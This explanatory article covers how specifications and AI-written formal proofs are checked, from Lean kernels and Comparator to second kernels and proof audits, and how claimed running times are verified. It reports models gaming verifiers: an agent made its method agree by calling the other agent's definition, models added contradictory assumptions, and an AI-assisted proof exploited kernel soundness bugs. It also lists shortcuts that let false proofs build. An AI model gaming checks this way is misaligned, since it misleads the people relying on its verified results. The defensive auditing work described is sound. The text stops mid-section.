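Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, evaluated the specifications without any program. Six models wrote specifications for 164 simple Python tasks in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. Another step inserted particular inputs and outputs into each specification. A model then had to prove that the specification accepts every known correct output, on average 756 per task. It also tried to prove that the specification accepts any of ten wrong outputs, produced by deliberately damaged programs. A specification passed if every proof for a correct output succeeded and every attempt for a wrong output failed.

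Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, passing on 28% of the tasks, followed by GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus with 15% each. DeepSeek V3.1 came last with 1.2%. These models date from 2025, and the scores probably understate even their ability. Specifications that human experts had written and reviewed met the first condition on only 30% of the tasks, because the model often could not find the proofs. Syntax errors also eliminated 22% of Gemini's specifications and many more from the other models.

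Every specification that accepted all the correct outputs also passed the test of whether it rejected wrong ones. Qian and colleagues found many incomplete specifications, but the tasks here were simpler. The test was also lenient, because the model's judgment that a specification rejected a wrong output was enough, without a proof.

### Checking that wrong programs fail

A specification can be tested much like a program. In an example from Vempaty and colleagues, the postcondition for finding the largest number in a list requires only that the result be at least 0. For the list 5, 3, 7, this postcondition accepts the wrong answer 0. VeriContest automates this kind of check by turning a postcondition into a program and running it on outputs known to be right or wrong.

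Another method keeps the specification and changes the program. *MutDafny* (2025) makes small changes to a verified Dafny program and runs the verifier again. If a changed program still passes, either the change was harmless or the specification is too weak. In one example, deleting an "if" block makes a program always return an empty list, and Dafny still accepts it. Amster and colleagues describe a more aggressive system, AlphaVerus, which tries to write a trivial program that satisfies the specification.

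*SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark of real software problems with formal proofs, tested its specifications on 25,457 programs with such alterations. The specifications rejected 25,163 of them, or about 98.8%. The paper treats this as a measure of how strict the specifications are, not of whether they are correct. A specification that exactly describes a faulty program would also reject nearly every altered version, including the one that fixes the fault. The method therefore needs some correct outputs from an independent source.

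### Comparing independent readings

Two people or models can formalize the same request separately, and a solver can then look for a case on which their versions disagree. Any such case proves that at least one version is wrong. The person who made the request can judge the case easily, because they see a particular input and two possible outputs instead of a page of logic.

The versions have to be independent of each other. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026), one agent formalizes eligibility rules and another writes a Dafny method for the same rules. The second agent can make the two versions agree by having its method call the first agent's definition. Dafny accepts this, so the researchers searched for such calls and removed those cases from their results.

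Even honest agreement is limited evidence, because models tend to misread a request in the same way. Shashank gave three models ten programming tasks that each contained a planted conflict. The programs passed all the models' own tests but violated the requests in 33 places. Comparing two independent formal readings, along with other checks, caught 30 of these violations. The remaining three came from one task, in which both readings and all three models had interpreted an ambiguous phrase the same way. Adding another reading of that phrase exposed them.

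### Translating back into English

Someone who can't read Lean or Dafny can ask a model to explain a specification in English. But a model that has seen the request may just repeat it. Amster and colleagues therefore use two models in their tool, claimcheck. The first translates the specification without seeing the request, and the second compares the translation with the request.

In one example, the request was to remove the first element of an array, but the specification defined the result as the items from position 0 up to, but not including, the last position. The first model's output described this as keeping everything except the last element, and the second model detected that the specification removed the last element instead of the first.

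The test of claimcheck used 3,234 pairs of requests and formal statements. About a third of the pairs contained harmless rewrites, so a judge could not succeed just by detecting edits. The score averages the share of faithful statements that the judge accepts and the share of unfaithful ones that it flags. A single model shown both texts scored 80% to 84%, depending on the formal language, and claimcheck scored 88% to 93%. Giving the single model claimcheck's hints about harmless rewrites and common errors closed around half of the gap.

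Most of the remaining gain came from fewer false alarms. For Lean, claimcheck caught fewer of the unfaithful statements (88%) than the single model with hints did (96%). A stronger judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored between 91% and 95% without the extra step, and adding the step made almost no difference once the judge had the hints. The benchmark consists of short statements with planted errors, and many of these statements simply say the opposite of the request. Real errors in thousands of lines of definitions are probably much harder to find.

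A longer version of this method translates the English back into a formal statement and has a solver compare the result with the original formal statement. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) treats a match as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful translation. If the first translation drops a condition, the English version may omit it too, and the two formal statements will then match despite the error.

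### Human review

People still find errors that automatic checks miss. When the developers of the vericoding benchmark, a collection of tasks for formally verified programming, read their specifications by hand, they found about a tenth too weak and another sixth poorly translated from the original task, according to Amster and colleagues. The work is slow. Yang and colleagues needed several person-weeks to write and review specifications for 164 small tasks, and they do not claim the results are error-free.

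De Moura suggests making the specification easier to read by writing it as a slow but obviously correct program, such as one that sorts by trying every order of the items. If a model proves that its fast version is equivalent, reviewers need to understand only the slow one.

Sometimes a request contradicts itself. In one of Shashank's tasks, a shop wants a checkout function that gives free shipping on orders of $50 or more and never lowers the total when a customer adds items. No program can do both, because an order of $49.99 costs $54.98 with shipping, while an order of $50.00 costs $50.00. All three models identified the conflict, but each resolved it differently, wrote at least 134 tests and passed them all. Shashank's system instead returned the two orders as an example, with a question about which rule to relax.

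## Can the proof checker be trusted when a model writes the proof?

Even with the right specification, a user relies on the software that accepted the proof. Proof assistants have long protected people from honest mistakes, such as a forgotten case. But if a model is rewarded whenever Lean accepts a file, it is also rewarded when Lean accepts one wrongly. In the AlgoVeri tests, Dafny accepted some programs only because the model had added a contradictory assumption.

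The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. This means the checks should still work if a model cheats, not that models usually do.

### What a user has to trust

Most of Lean is outside the trusted base, which consists of the parts whose failure could cause Lean to accept a false theorem. The kernel checks each finished proof in a fully explicit form called a proof term, so if a bug in a tactic produces an invalid proof, the kernel normally rejects it.

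The kernel is the most important part. A fault that lets it accept a proof of a contradiction, and therefore a proof of any statement, is called a soundness bug.

The user also has to trust the axioms, the statements that Lean accepts without proof. Three are standard, and Mathlib relies on the same three:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: objects that a mathematician has declared equivalent can become equal, as 1/2 and 2/4 are equal as fractions.
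- `Classical.choice`: one can pick an element from any collection that isn't empty.

Most mathematicians use all three without a second thought. But anyone can declare another axiom in a Lean file, including a false one.

When a proof relies on compiled code for a calculation, the compiler must be trusted too. Lean's kernel can do calculations itself, but slowly, so an author can instead have Lean compile a calculation into machine code, run it and accept the result. A compiler bug can then make a false theorem provable. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes an example that the security company Trail of Bits found while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. By Lean's definition, a piece of text taken from far beyond the end of a text is empty, but the compiled code returned the whole text. The company used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in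 a few lines. The kernel was not at fault, and Lean's list of the axioms behind the theorem included an extra one for the compiled calculation. Lean's developers have since repaired the function.

Proof checking also depends on the runtime, the operating system and the hardware. Lean's official kernel uses an outside library, GMP, for arithmetic with large numbers. Since September 2026, Lean has required GMP 6.3.0 or newer, because bugs in older versions could make it accept false results in rare cases.

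### Shortcuts that compile

A successful build is weak evidence by itself. Sonny, in *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, presents seven tiny Lean files that all build without errors. One is an honest proof that 2 + 2 = 4. Five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one calls 1 a prime number. The six misleading files need different checks:

| Shortcut | Files | What detects it |
|---|---|---|
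| A changed definition or type | 3 | reading the statement and its definitions |
| A gap or an added axiom | 2 | listing the axioms |
| A theorem that never went to the kernel | 1 | replaying the proofs in a kernel |

An author can leave a gap in a proof with the keyword `sorry`, which tells Lean to accept a claim without proof for now. Lean warns about that claim, but a later theorem that depends on it gets the same blue check marks in the editor as a theorem with a complete proof. Lean records each gap as an axiom, so the command that lists a theorem's axioms shows whether the theorem depends on a gap, even indirectly. It also shows any axiom the theorem uses that somebody has added.

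A changed definition is harder to detect. If a file gives the plus sign a new meaning, "2 + 2 = 5" can be a true statement with a valid proof, and every kernel should accept it. ammkrn notes in *Adversarial inputs* that a checker does not protect against declarations that are logically sound but designed to fool a human reader. In a large project, the changed definition may be in a file that no referee would think to open.

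Lean lets users extend it with their own programs, which run while Lean builds a file. Such a program can add a theorem to Lean's records without the kernel checking it. It can also do whatever any other program can do on that computer, such as deleting files or tampering with the checking tools.

### Comparator and second kernels

Comparator is a tool that checks proofs from people or models the user doesn't trust. The Lean Focused Research Organization (FRO), which develops Lean, built it for competitions in which language models write the proofs. The user writes a short file with the theorem's statement and a list of permitted axioms, and the other party supplies a file with the proof. Comparator then does the following:

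1. It builds both files in a sandbox, a restricted environment that keeps a program from changing the rest of the computer.
2. It exports the results into a format that other programs can read.
3. It confirms that every definition used in the statement is the same in both files.
4. It confirms that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
5. It sends everything in the proof file through the kernel again and, if the user wishes, through a second kernel.

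Step 3 protects against a changed plus sign, because the user's own file determines what the symbols mean. It cannot help if that file states the wrong theorem, and it works only partly when the user leaves a definition for the prover to fill in. The documentation for Lean's *Comparator* gives the example of a challenge to determine whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. The prover has to fill in an answer and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to it. The user expects "true" or "false", but a prover can fill in the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. Such challenges always need a further check, possibly by a person.

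Lean keeps the full proof terms, so any suitable program can check them as a second kernel. The main second kernel is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust. When both kernels are on, a false proof has to get past both, so Comparator's guarantee requires only one of them to be correct.

### The Collatz "disproof" and other faults of 2026

The Collatz conjecture is about a procedure that takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, and otherwise multiplies it by 3 and adds 1, then repeats this with the result. Starting from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1.

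On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture. It had no gaps, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the fault. The Lean team had a fix one hour later (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*).

Lean's kernel had skipped a check on certain complicated data types, such as a tree in which every node holds a list of smaller trees. nanoda did make that check, but it had an unrelated fault, which its developers had already fixed in a newer version. The proof used both faults by putting something that the old nanoda would accept where Lean's kernel skipped the check. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that the model had seen the public report about nanoda.

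Comparator alone would not have helped, because it relies on the same kernel. A current copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof. Another checker, lean4lean, shared the official kernel's fault because its author had copied that part of the design. A second kernel therefore adds the most protection when its author has not copied the first.

Some people suggested restricting the programs that extend Lean, since the fault could be reached only through them. De Moura rejects this because an attacker could bypass them by writing Lean's stored files directly. He thinks the kernel has to reject bad input wherever it comes from.

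A few days earlier, Patrick Hulin had found a separate fault with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), it could be exploited only if a hostile program ran in the same process as the kernel, so it did not affect people who used Comparator.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched the kernel with a cybersecurity model and found several more bugs, all of which nanoda caught. The list of fixes in *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) shows that at least one would have got past Comparator if a second kernel was not enabled.

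In September, Lean's developers fixed three more faults that Selsam had found with OpenAI's internal models. The release notes, *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), report that nanoda had also accepted the false proof for one of them. Another fault was in the runtime, which keeps a 32-bit count of how many parts of a program are using each object. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, a specially built proof could push the count past its maximum, the same kind of overflow that broke binary search in Java. This could lead to a proof of a contradiction. Kernels that do not use Lean's runtime were unaffected.

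Other proof assistants had similar problems. People working with Claude found seven faults in Rocq. In August, Red Hat (2026) also recorded a medium-severity security vulnerability in the Rocq component that checks whether recursive functions finish. Rocq's logic depends on that check, because a function such as f(n) = f(n) + 1 never finishes, and accepting it would make 0 equal to 1.

### Rare faults or a harder search?

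Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean at the FRO, recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that people found very few soundness bugs in Lean for many years, followed by a short spike in 2026 once models became good at finding them. He has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug without being explicitly asked to. The bugs found also needed deliberately constructed input, so a mathematician formalizing a proof in good faith was very unlikely to run into one.

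Less reassuringly, the faults had been there for people to find, and models found many of them in one summer. A good exploit also looks like any other accepted proof until somebody examines it, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that unexamined proofs contain none. Nor can we infer from the number of repairs how many faults remain. A long and equally determined search that found nothing would be better evidence that few do.

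Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks Lean's kernel does too much. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) compares it with systems such as HOL Light, which construct data types and recursive functions from a few basic rules. This is tedious, but it happens outside the kernel, so a mistake in it cannot create a contradiction. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated data types, and the Collatz fault was in that part of the kernel.

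Paulson also doubts the value of second kernels. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the main kernel missed. Two days after his post, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught the first group of Selsam's faults. This only partly answers Paulson, because Selsam was looking for weaknesses and nobody had believed a false theorem. The invalid September proof that both kernels accepted supports Paulson's doubts, but a second kernel still has some use, since it rejected most of the other proofs.

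### Checkers with their own proofs

The developers' longer-term answer is to prove the checkers correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts can be read as a true statement about sets. A contradiction is never true, so con-leche can never accept one as long as set theory itself is consistent.

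The official kernel checked this proof, which makes the argument slightly circular. A fault in the official kernel would undermine the argument only if con-leche's proof depended on that fault, which seems unlikely for a proof written under supervision. The proof also doesn't cover the compiler and runtime used to run con-leche. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. A bug in Lean's runtime is unlikely to exist in Rust's as well.

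The extra safety does not make checking slower. On Mathlib, con-leche executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel and finishes in about 100 seconds with eight threads. Lean 4.35, from October 2026, includes con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and lean4lean, and the command `lake check --paranoid` runs all four along with the official kernel. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, people used con-leche to check it.

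### How to audit a machine-written proof

Someone who receives a Lean proof from a model can check it in four steps:

1. **Match the statement.** Write the theorem in a separate file that imports only trusted definitions, ideally just Mathlib, and compare it with what the proof claims to show. A person who knows both Lean and the subject has to judge whether it is the right theorem.
2. **Compile in a sandbox.** Build everything from source on an isolated machine, and don't open the proof in Lean anywhere else first, because merely building it runs its code. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* adds that the build must actually include the file with the main theorem. A project can otherwise compile without errors while Lean never looks at the proof.
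3. **List the axioms.** Only the three standard ones should appear. An entry for a gap means that the proof is incomplete, and an entry for the compiler means that it relies on a compiled calculation, which the external checkers cannot confirm.
4. **Replay in a second kernel.** Use current versions of both kernels, since the Collatz proof passed an old nanoda that a newer one had already replaced.

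Comparator automates most of this, apart from deciding whether the theorem is the right one.

### The cost for Fermat's Last Theorem

Auditing a few hundred lines takes minutes. Anthropic, which develops Claude, published a far larger proof in September 2026. Dozens of Claude agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in about 13 million lines of Lean. Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a human project to formalize the same theorem, to examine the proof. He tried to compile it in a sandbox on his own computer and very quickly ran out of memory, as he recounts on the Xena blog. He told Anthropic he could say nothing about the proof until he saw it compile, and Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory.

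A full build on such a machine takes 5 hours and 52 minutes, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. That is up to 563 hours of work for a single core, and nearly twenty times as long as Mathlib takes. Part of the time goes to repeated work, because the agents proved each theorem separately and about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are copies of code elsewhere in the project.

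Working separately also meant that the agents' platform checked each of the 29,511 theorems on the assumption that the theorems it relied on were true. A circular chain of theorems could pass every individual check without being proved from the axioms. One of the agents pointed this out within half an hour of the last theorem being proved and advised against announcing the result yet. The team recompiled every theorem the next morning. The day after, they built the whole proof as one project, set up to fail if it contained a gap or any axiom beyond the three allowed. Comparator then matched the statement to a reference file that imports only Mathlib, and nanoda, with small changes to make it faster, accepted every declaration.

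Buzzard also looked for cheating. He asked an AI agent to find every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, since an exploit would probably need such code. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that the agent returned roughly 100 lines, which defined a convenience tactic. Buzzard concluded that a hack was extremely unlikely, partly because the code plainly develops the mathematics that the theorem needs. The check would be weaker if the agent missed a line, and 13 million lines are too many for a person to read.

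Keeping such a proof up to date also takes a lot of work. Moving it from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, which contains the July kernel repairs, meant changing 26% of the proof files, and 19% needed individual attention.

Larger proofs are already appearing. De Moura mentions a project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and he acknowledges that the current way of running external kernels does not scale to that size. Until that changes, only one kernel may check the largest proofs, which are also the hardest for people to read.

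### The matrix multiplication rebuild

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI published a 111-page paper and a Lean proof of its theorem about the exact exponent of matrix multiplication. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an independent rebuild, completed on 5 December, that shows the procedure at a more ordinary size. The auditors compiled the 592 modules that the theorem depends on, about 258,000 lines, against a fixed version of Mathlib. They wrote their own configuration file and ran none of OpenAI's build scripts, which could have contained unwanted code. Both the official kernel and nanoda accepted all 95,910 declarations, which had no gaps and used only the three standard axioms.

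The paper's consequence for how large an electronic circuit must be to detect a repeated item in a list had been only partly formalized. OpenAI's Lean proof covered a special kind of network, and the step from those networks to ordinary circuits was only in prose. The auditors proved that step in Lean. They also constructed working circuits for lists of every size the theorem covers, which showed that the result was not vacuous. To test their tools, they planted two faulty proofs, and the checkers rejected both.

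The Lean check did not cover the paper's bound for matrices of each particular size, which has no formal proof, and OpenAI's own records listed the formalization's review status as "unchecked". For one of the results, the paper cites two companion papers, while the Lean code proves what it needs without them. A mistake in the paper's own argument could therefore still have gone unnoticed, even though the two kernels confirmed the theorem.

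## How is a claimed running time checked?

A program can be proved correct and still be far too slow. Linear search and binary search can meet the same postcondition, but on a sorted list of 1.5 billion items, linear search may take 1.5 billion comparisons, while binary search takes at most 31 passes through its loop. Proving termination doesn't distinguish the two programs either, because it shows only that each loop eventually ends.

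Researchers usually state running times as asymptotic bounds, which describe how the number of steps grows with input size. If a program runs in O(n²) time, there are constants c and n₀ such that it takes at most c·n² steps on every input of size n ≥ n₀. The bound doesn't specify either constant, and both can be enormous.

### What timings can show

Doubling the input size n makes a program take about four times as long if it takes about n² steps, and about eight times as long if it takes about n³. Timing a program at several sizes can therefore show that it is slower than claimed. But a few measurements cannot confirm the claim, which covers every size above some n₀.

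Suppose a program takes n² + n³/1,000,000,000 steps. Doubling n from 10,000 to 20,000 multiplies the number of steps by 4.00004, which looks like n² growth. For n far above a billion, the n³ term dominates, and doubling n multiplies the number of steps by almost eight.

Timings also depend on the inputs. A simple version of quicksort, a sorting method, repeatedly splits a list by comparing every item with the first one. It makes about 25 million comparisons to sort a million items in random order, but about 500 billion if the list is already sorted. Someone who timed it only on random lists would miss the worst case, which a bound normally describes.

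### Why a bound needs a machine model

A bound also depends on what counts as one step. Starting with the number 2 and squaring repeatedly, 40 times in all, takes 40 steps if each multiplication counts as one. The result has more than a trillion binary digits, so the same computation takes more than a trillion steps if writing each digit counts as one.

A machine model is an idealised computer that settles such questions. The results in this section use several models:

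| Machine model | What costs one step | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Multitape Turing machine | reading and writing one symbol on each tape and moving along by at most one cell | integer multiplication |
| Arithmetic circuit | one arithmetic operation on two numbers of any size | matrix multiplication |
| Linear circuit | one weighted sum of two numbers | Fourier transform |

The choice of machine model hardly matters for some claims. Moving an algorithm from an ordinary computer to a Turing machine can square the number of steps or worse, but we would still call an algorithm that takes 2^n steps exponential. The choice matters much more when the claimed saving is less than a factor of log n, because changing the model can easily change the running time by more than that.

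### Strassen's recurrence

A short calculation is often enough to prove a bound. Strassen's method multiplies two n-by-n matrices by cutting each into four blocks of half the width, then doing seven multiplications and 18 additions or subtractions of blocks. Each block has (n/2)² entries, so the additions and subtractions take 18(n/2)² = 4.5n² operations.

Let T(n) be the total number of operations when n is a power of two. Then

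T(n) = 7T(n/2) + 4.5n², with T(1) = 1.

Researchers usually write this as T(n) = 7T(n/2) + O(n²), because the 4.5 doesn't affect the exponent.

The method keeps halving the blocks until they are single numbers, which takes log₂ n levels. After i halvings, there are 7^i products to compute, each of blocks with width n/2^i. The additions at that level cost 7^i · 4.5(n/2^i)² = 4.5n²(7/4)^i. Each level therefore costs 7/4 times as much as the one before. Adding up all the levels and the final multiplications gives

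T(n) = 7 · 7^(log₂ n) − 6n².

Since 7^(log₂ n) equals n^(log₂ 7), and log₂ 7 is about 2.807, the method takes O(n^2.81) operations. With eight block products instead of seven, the same calculation gives n^(log₂ 8) = n³. AlphaEvolve's scheme for four-by-four matrices gives the recurrence T(n) = 48T(n/4) + O(n²), so its exponent is log₄ 48, or about 2.79.

The exact formula also shows where the crossover point lies, which is the matrix size at which Strassen's method starts to take fewer operations than the schoolbook method. The schoolbook method takes 2n³ − n² operations. At n = 512, that is 268 million, compared with 281 million for Strassen's. At n = 1,024, Strassen's method takes fewer, with 1.97 billion against 2.15 billion. A program can lower the crossover point by using the schoolbook method for small blocks. Splitting the matrices only once saves operations even at n = 16, though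 moving the data may take longer than the arithmetic saved.

### Putting cost into a formal proof

In Lean, two functions are equal if they give the same output for every input. A fast sorting function therefore equals one that tries every possible order, so no theorem about the function alone can establish how long either takes to run. To prove a running time, the author has to describe the computation as well as its result.

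One way is to define what each instruction does together with what it costs, which computer scientists call a step-counting semantics. In the simplest version, the program carries a counter and adds 1 for every step. For binary search, let s be the number of passes completed so far. A suitable invariant is

2^s · (hi − lo) ≤ n.

The invariant holds at the start, when s = 0 and hi − lo = n. Each pass raises s by 1 and at least halves hi − lo, so the invariant stays true. If the loop starts another pass, hi − lo is at least 1, so 2^s is at most n. For 1.5 billion items, at most 30 passes can finish before the last one starts, so the loop makes at most 31 passes.

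Such a proof is reliable only if its step counts reflect how long each operation takes. The counter above adds one step for each pass, which includes reading the middle item. That is reasonable for an array, where a computer can jump to any position. In a linked list, where each item leads only to the next, reaching the middle may take millions of steps, so the same proof would badly underestimate the running time.

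A researcher can also define a whole machine inside the proof assistant, such as a Turing machine with its tapes and rules, then construct one that runs the algorithm and count its moves. This leaves little room for uncounted steps, but it is tedious, since even copying a number needs its own instructions and its own proof.

Circuits are much easier to define. A circuit is a fixed list of operations without loops, and its size is the length of the list. But each circuit handles only one input size n, so a bound for all n applies to a family of circuits, one for each n. The bound usually leaves out the work of finding the circuit for a given n.

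In most benchmarks for verified code, the postconditions describe only the output, not the running time. One likely reason is that including running time would take more work. The benchmark's designers would have to assign a step count to every operation, and the model would have to find a second set of invariants for the counter that tracks those steps. Even then, the proof would bound the number of steps in the source code, not the seconds on a particular processor. For programs of a few dozen lines, a time limit on some large inputs catches most slow solutions with little effort.

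### Matrix multiplication: exactly 9/4

The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the smallest power of n that algorithms for multiplying n × n matrices can reach or get arbitrarily close to. The product has n² entries, so ω is at least 2. Strassen's method shows it is at most 2.81. The best known upper bound fell only from 2.376 in 1990 to 2.371177 in August 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026).

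OpenAI's October release lowered the upper bound on ω to 9/4 for matrices of complex numbers, and other researchers soon proved the result again and extended it to other number systems. On 24 November, OpenAI published a proof that no algorithm has a smaller exponent, so ω is exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected ω to be 2.

Proving an upper bound only requires describing one algorithm and counting its steps. A lower bound has to cover every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of, so tests and timings can't support it. In *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch recalls that he had thought 9/4 might be optimal, but it had never occurred to him that there would be a proof.

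Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, outlines the argument that no algorithm can beat an exponent of 9/4 by a fixed margin. The paper shows how such an algorithm could be used to repeatedly shrink certain networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. A separate theorem sets a minimum size for these networks. Repeated shrinking would eventually take them below it, so the algorithm cannot exist.

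The paper also gives a lower bound for each matrix size. Multiplying n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions are free. For four-by-four matrices that means at least 12, which is consistent with the record of 48. An older bound was about 2.5n², and the new one is higher only when n is above roughly 625.

The Lean proof does not include the bound for each size. It uses a simple machine model in which a program is a list of additions, subtractions and multiplications, each counted as one step. The final results must equal the matrix product as an exact algebraic identity. The theorem is that the exponent is 9/4 over every field, meaning every number system with the usual four operations.

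The Lean model omits division, although the paper's theorem allows it. Omitting division makes an upper bound stronger, because an algorithm that doesn't divide also works on a machine that can, but it makes a lower bound weaker, because a faster algorithm might use division. As Maier explains, the difference is small here, because Strassen showed in 1973 that over infinite fields, such as the real numbers, divisions can be removed from an algorithm without changing the exponent.

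### The Fourier transform: a cost that depends on the constants

The Fourier transform turns n samples of a signal into the strengths of n frequencies. Each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, so computing the outputs separately takes about n² operations. The fast Fourier transform (FFT), which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, needs only about n log n. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) describes a second OpenAI paper from 24 November, which shows that the transform can be computed in fewer operations than the FFT uses.

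The paper uses linear circuits, in which each operation, or gate, computes a weighted sum of two numbers already available, with any constants as weights. It proves that the transform needs at least a constant times n√(log n) gates, and that a constant times n(log n)^(1/2 + ε) gates are enough for any ε > 0, where the second constant may depend on ε.

If the weights cannot be larger than 1, however, about n log n gates are necessary, as Jacques Morgenstern proved in 1973. His proof tracks the largest determinant that can be formed from the rows computed so far, which measures a kind of volume. This determinant starts at 1, and because the weights are at most 1, each gate can at most double it. The Fourier matrix has a determinant of size n^(n/2), so a circuit for it needs at least log₂(n^(n/2)) = (n/2) log₂ n gates.

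Both theorems are true, and together they imply that any circuit much smaller than the FFT must use larger weights, which can magnify rounding errors on a real computer. Circuit size does not reflect how large the weights are or how long it takes to move data in memory, which is much of the running time in practice. For a million samples, log₂ n is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so the saving would be at most a factor of four or five even if the constants were equal.

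The Lean proof covers both bounds in the same circuit model as the paper. It leaves out a consequence for multiplying polynomials.

### Integer multiplication: a bound without a Lean proof

Fast methods for multiplying large integers also use the Fourier transform. *What AI math is like* (vitalik.eth, 2026) illustrates this with 1234 × 5678. Multiplying the digits and adding the products that share a position gives 5, 16, 34, 60, 61, 52 and 32. Carrying the tens to the left then turns these sums into 7,006,652. With the Fourier transform, fast methods compute all the sums together, without multiplying every digit of one number by every digit of the other.

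*Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*, by Harvey and van der Hoeven, uses Fourier transforms to multiply two n-bit integers in O(n log n) steps on a multitape Turing machine. Most experts thought this was the best possible bound. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts lowers it to O(n(log n)^(1−ε)), where ε is 2^−182.

This saving is negligible for any realistic number. If the hidden constants were the same, the new method would take half as long only when log n reached 2^(2^182), where the exponent 2^182 has 55 digits. vitalik.eth calls the method "galactic", the field's word for such algorithms, and adds that it has already been improved upon.

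Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, nevertheless calls the improvement enormous. Earlier records had cut the bound by less than a factor of log log n, which grows more slowly than any fixed power of log n, even with an exponent as small as 2^−182. Asymptotically, the new algorithm is therefore a bigger advance than those of 2007 and 2021.

Harvey considered the result plausible but had not checked most of the details. He had given up on reading the manuscript and relied on explanations from Claude. As of 20 October, he knew of no Lean proof and wrote that one would greatly increase his confidence if an expert had also checked the theorem's statement. The November result on the Fourier transform doesn't replace such a proof, because it counts adding two exact numbers as one step, while a Turing machine has to process every digit.

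### A faster algorithm for 3-SAT

A 3-SAT problem consists of clauses such as "x is true, y is false or z is true". The task is to decide whether the n variables can be set to true or false so that every clause holds. Trying every combination takes about 2^n steps, and the best methods people have found take about 1.31^n.

Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. It states that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Researchers have used it to derive hundreds of lower bounds for other problems.

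On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the hypothesis. The algorithm does more than decide whether a solution exists, since it counts all of them. For clauses of any fixed maximum length, it takes

2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

steps, multiplied by a polynomial in the numbers of variables and clauses, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. The factor log log n / √(log n) tends to zero as n grows. Whatever c is, the exponent therefore falls below cn eventually, and the hypothesis is false.

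Anthropic published a different algorithm a day later. According to Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a Claude research model had found the core of the algorithm on 16 October without human input. The algorithm also counts solutions and has a Lean proof.

To count solutions, the algorithms turn the formula into a network. The network has a node for each variable and each clause, and a wire connects each variable to every clause that contains it. For example, the formula "x or y is true, and x is false or z is true" gives four wires, two of them from x. Each wire carries a 0 or a 1. A variable's node has the value 1 if all its wires carry the same bit, and 0 otherwise. A clause's node has the value 1 if the bits on its wires satisfy the clause.

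Contracting the network means multiplying the values of all its nodes for each of the 16 ways to put bits on the wires, then adding up the products. The product is 0 whenever the two wires from x carry different bits. The other eight cases correspond to the eight choices for x, y and z, and the product is 1 exactly when the choice is a solution. The total is therefore the number of solutions, which is 4.

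Adding up all the cases for a network with s wires takes 2^s products, which is no better than trying every choice. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (2026) restates the main new theorem, that 2^O(s/√(log s)) steps are enough, apart from a polynomial factor, if no node has too many wires.

*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) describes how the algorithm works. The algorithm uses a sum of simpler terms, some added and some subtracted, in place of the tests of whether wires agree. Each term lets the algorithm merge groups of nodes with little computation, and the algorithm then applies the same method to the resulting smaller network.

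Each further level of this process squares K, the number of nodes the method can handle, and divides the exponent per wire by √2. Squaring K doubles log K, so after j levels log K is 2^j times as large, and the exponent has shrunk by a factor of 2^(j/2), the square root of 2^j. The √(log n) in the bound comes from this square root. The exponent therefore shrinks slowly, and cutting it to a tenth requires log K to grow a hundredfold.

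The method works directly for formulas with few clauses per variable. The algorithm must first split denser formulas into many sparser ones, which adds the factor log log n.

### What the Lean proof of the refutation covers

OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a weaker bound than the manuscript, with the square of log log n:

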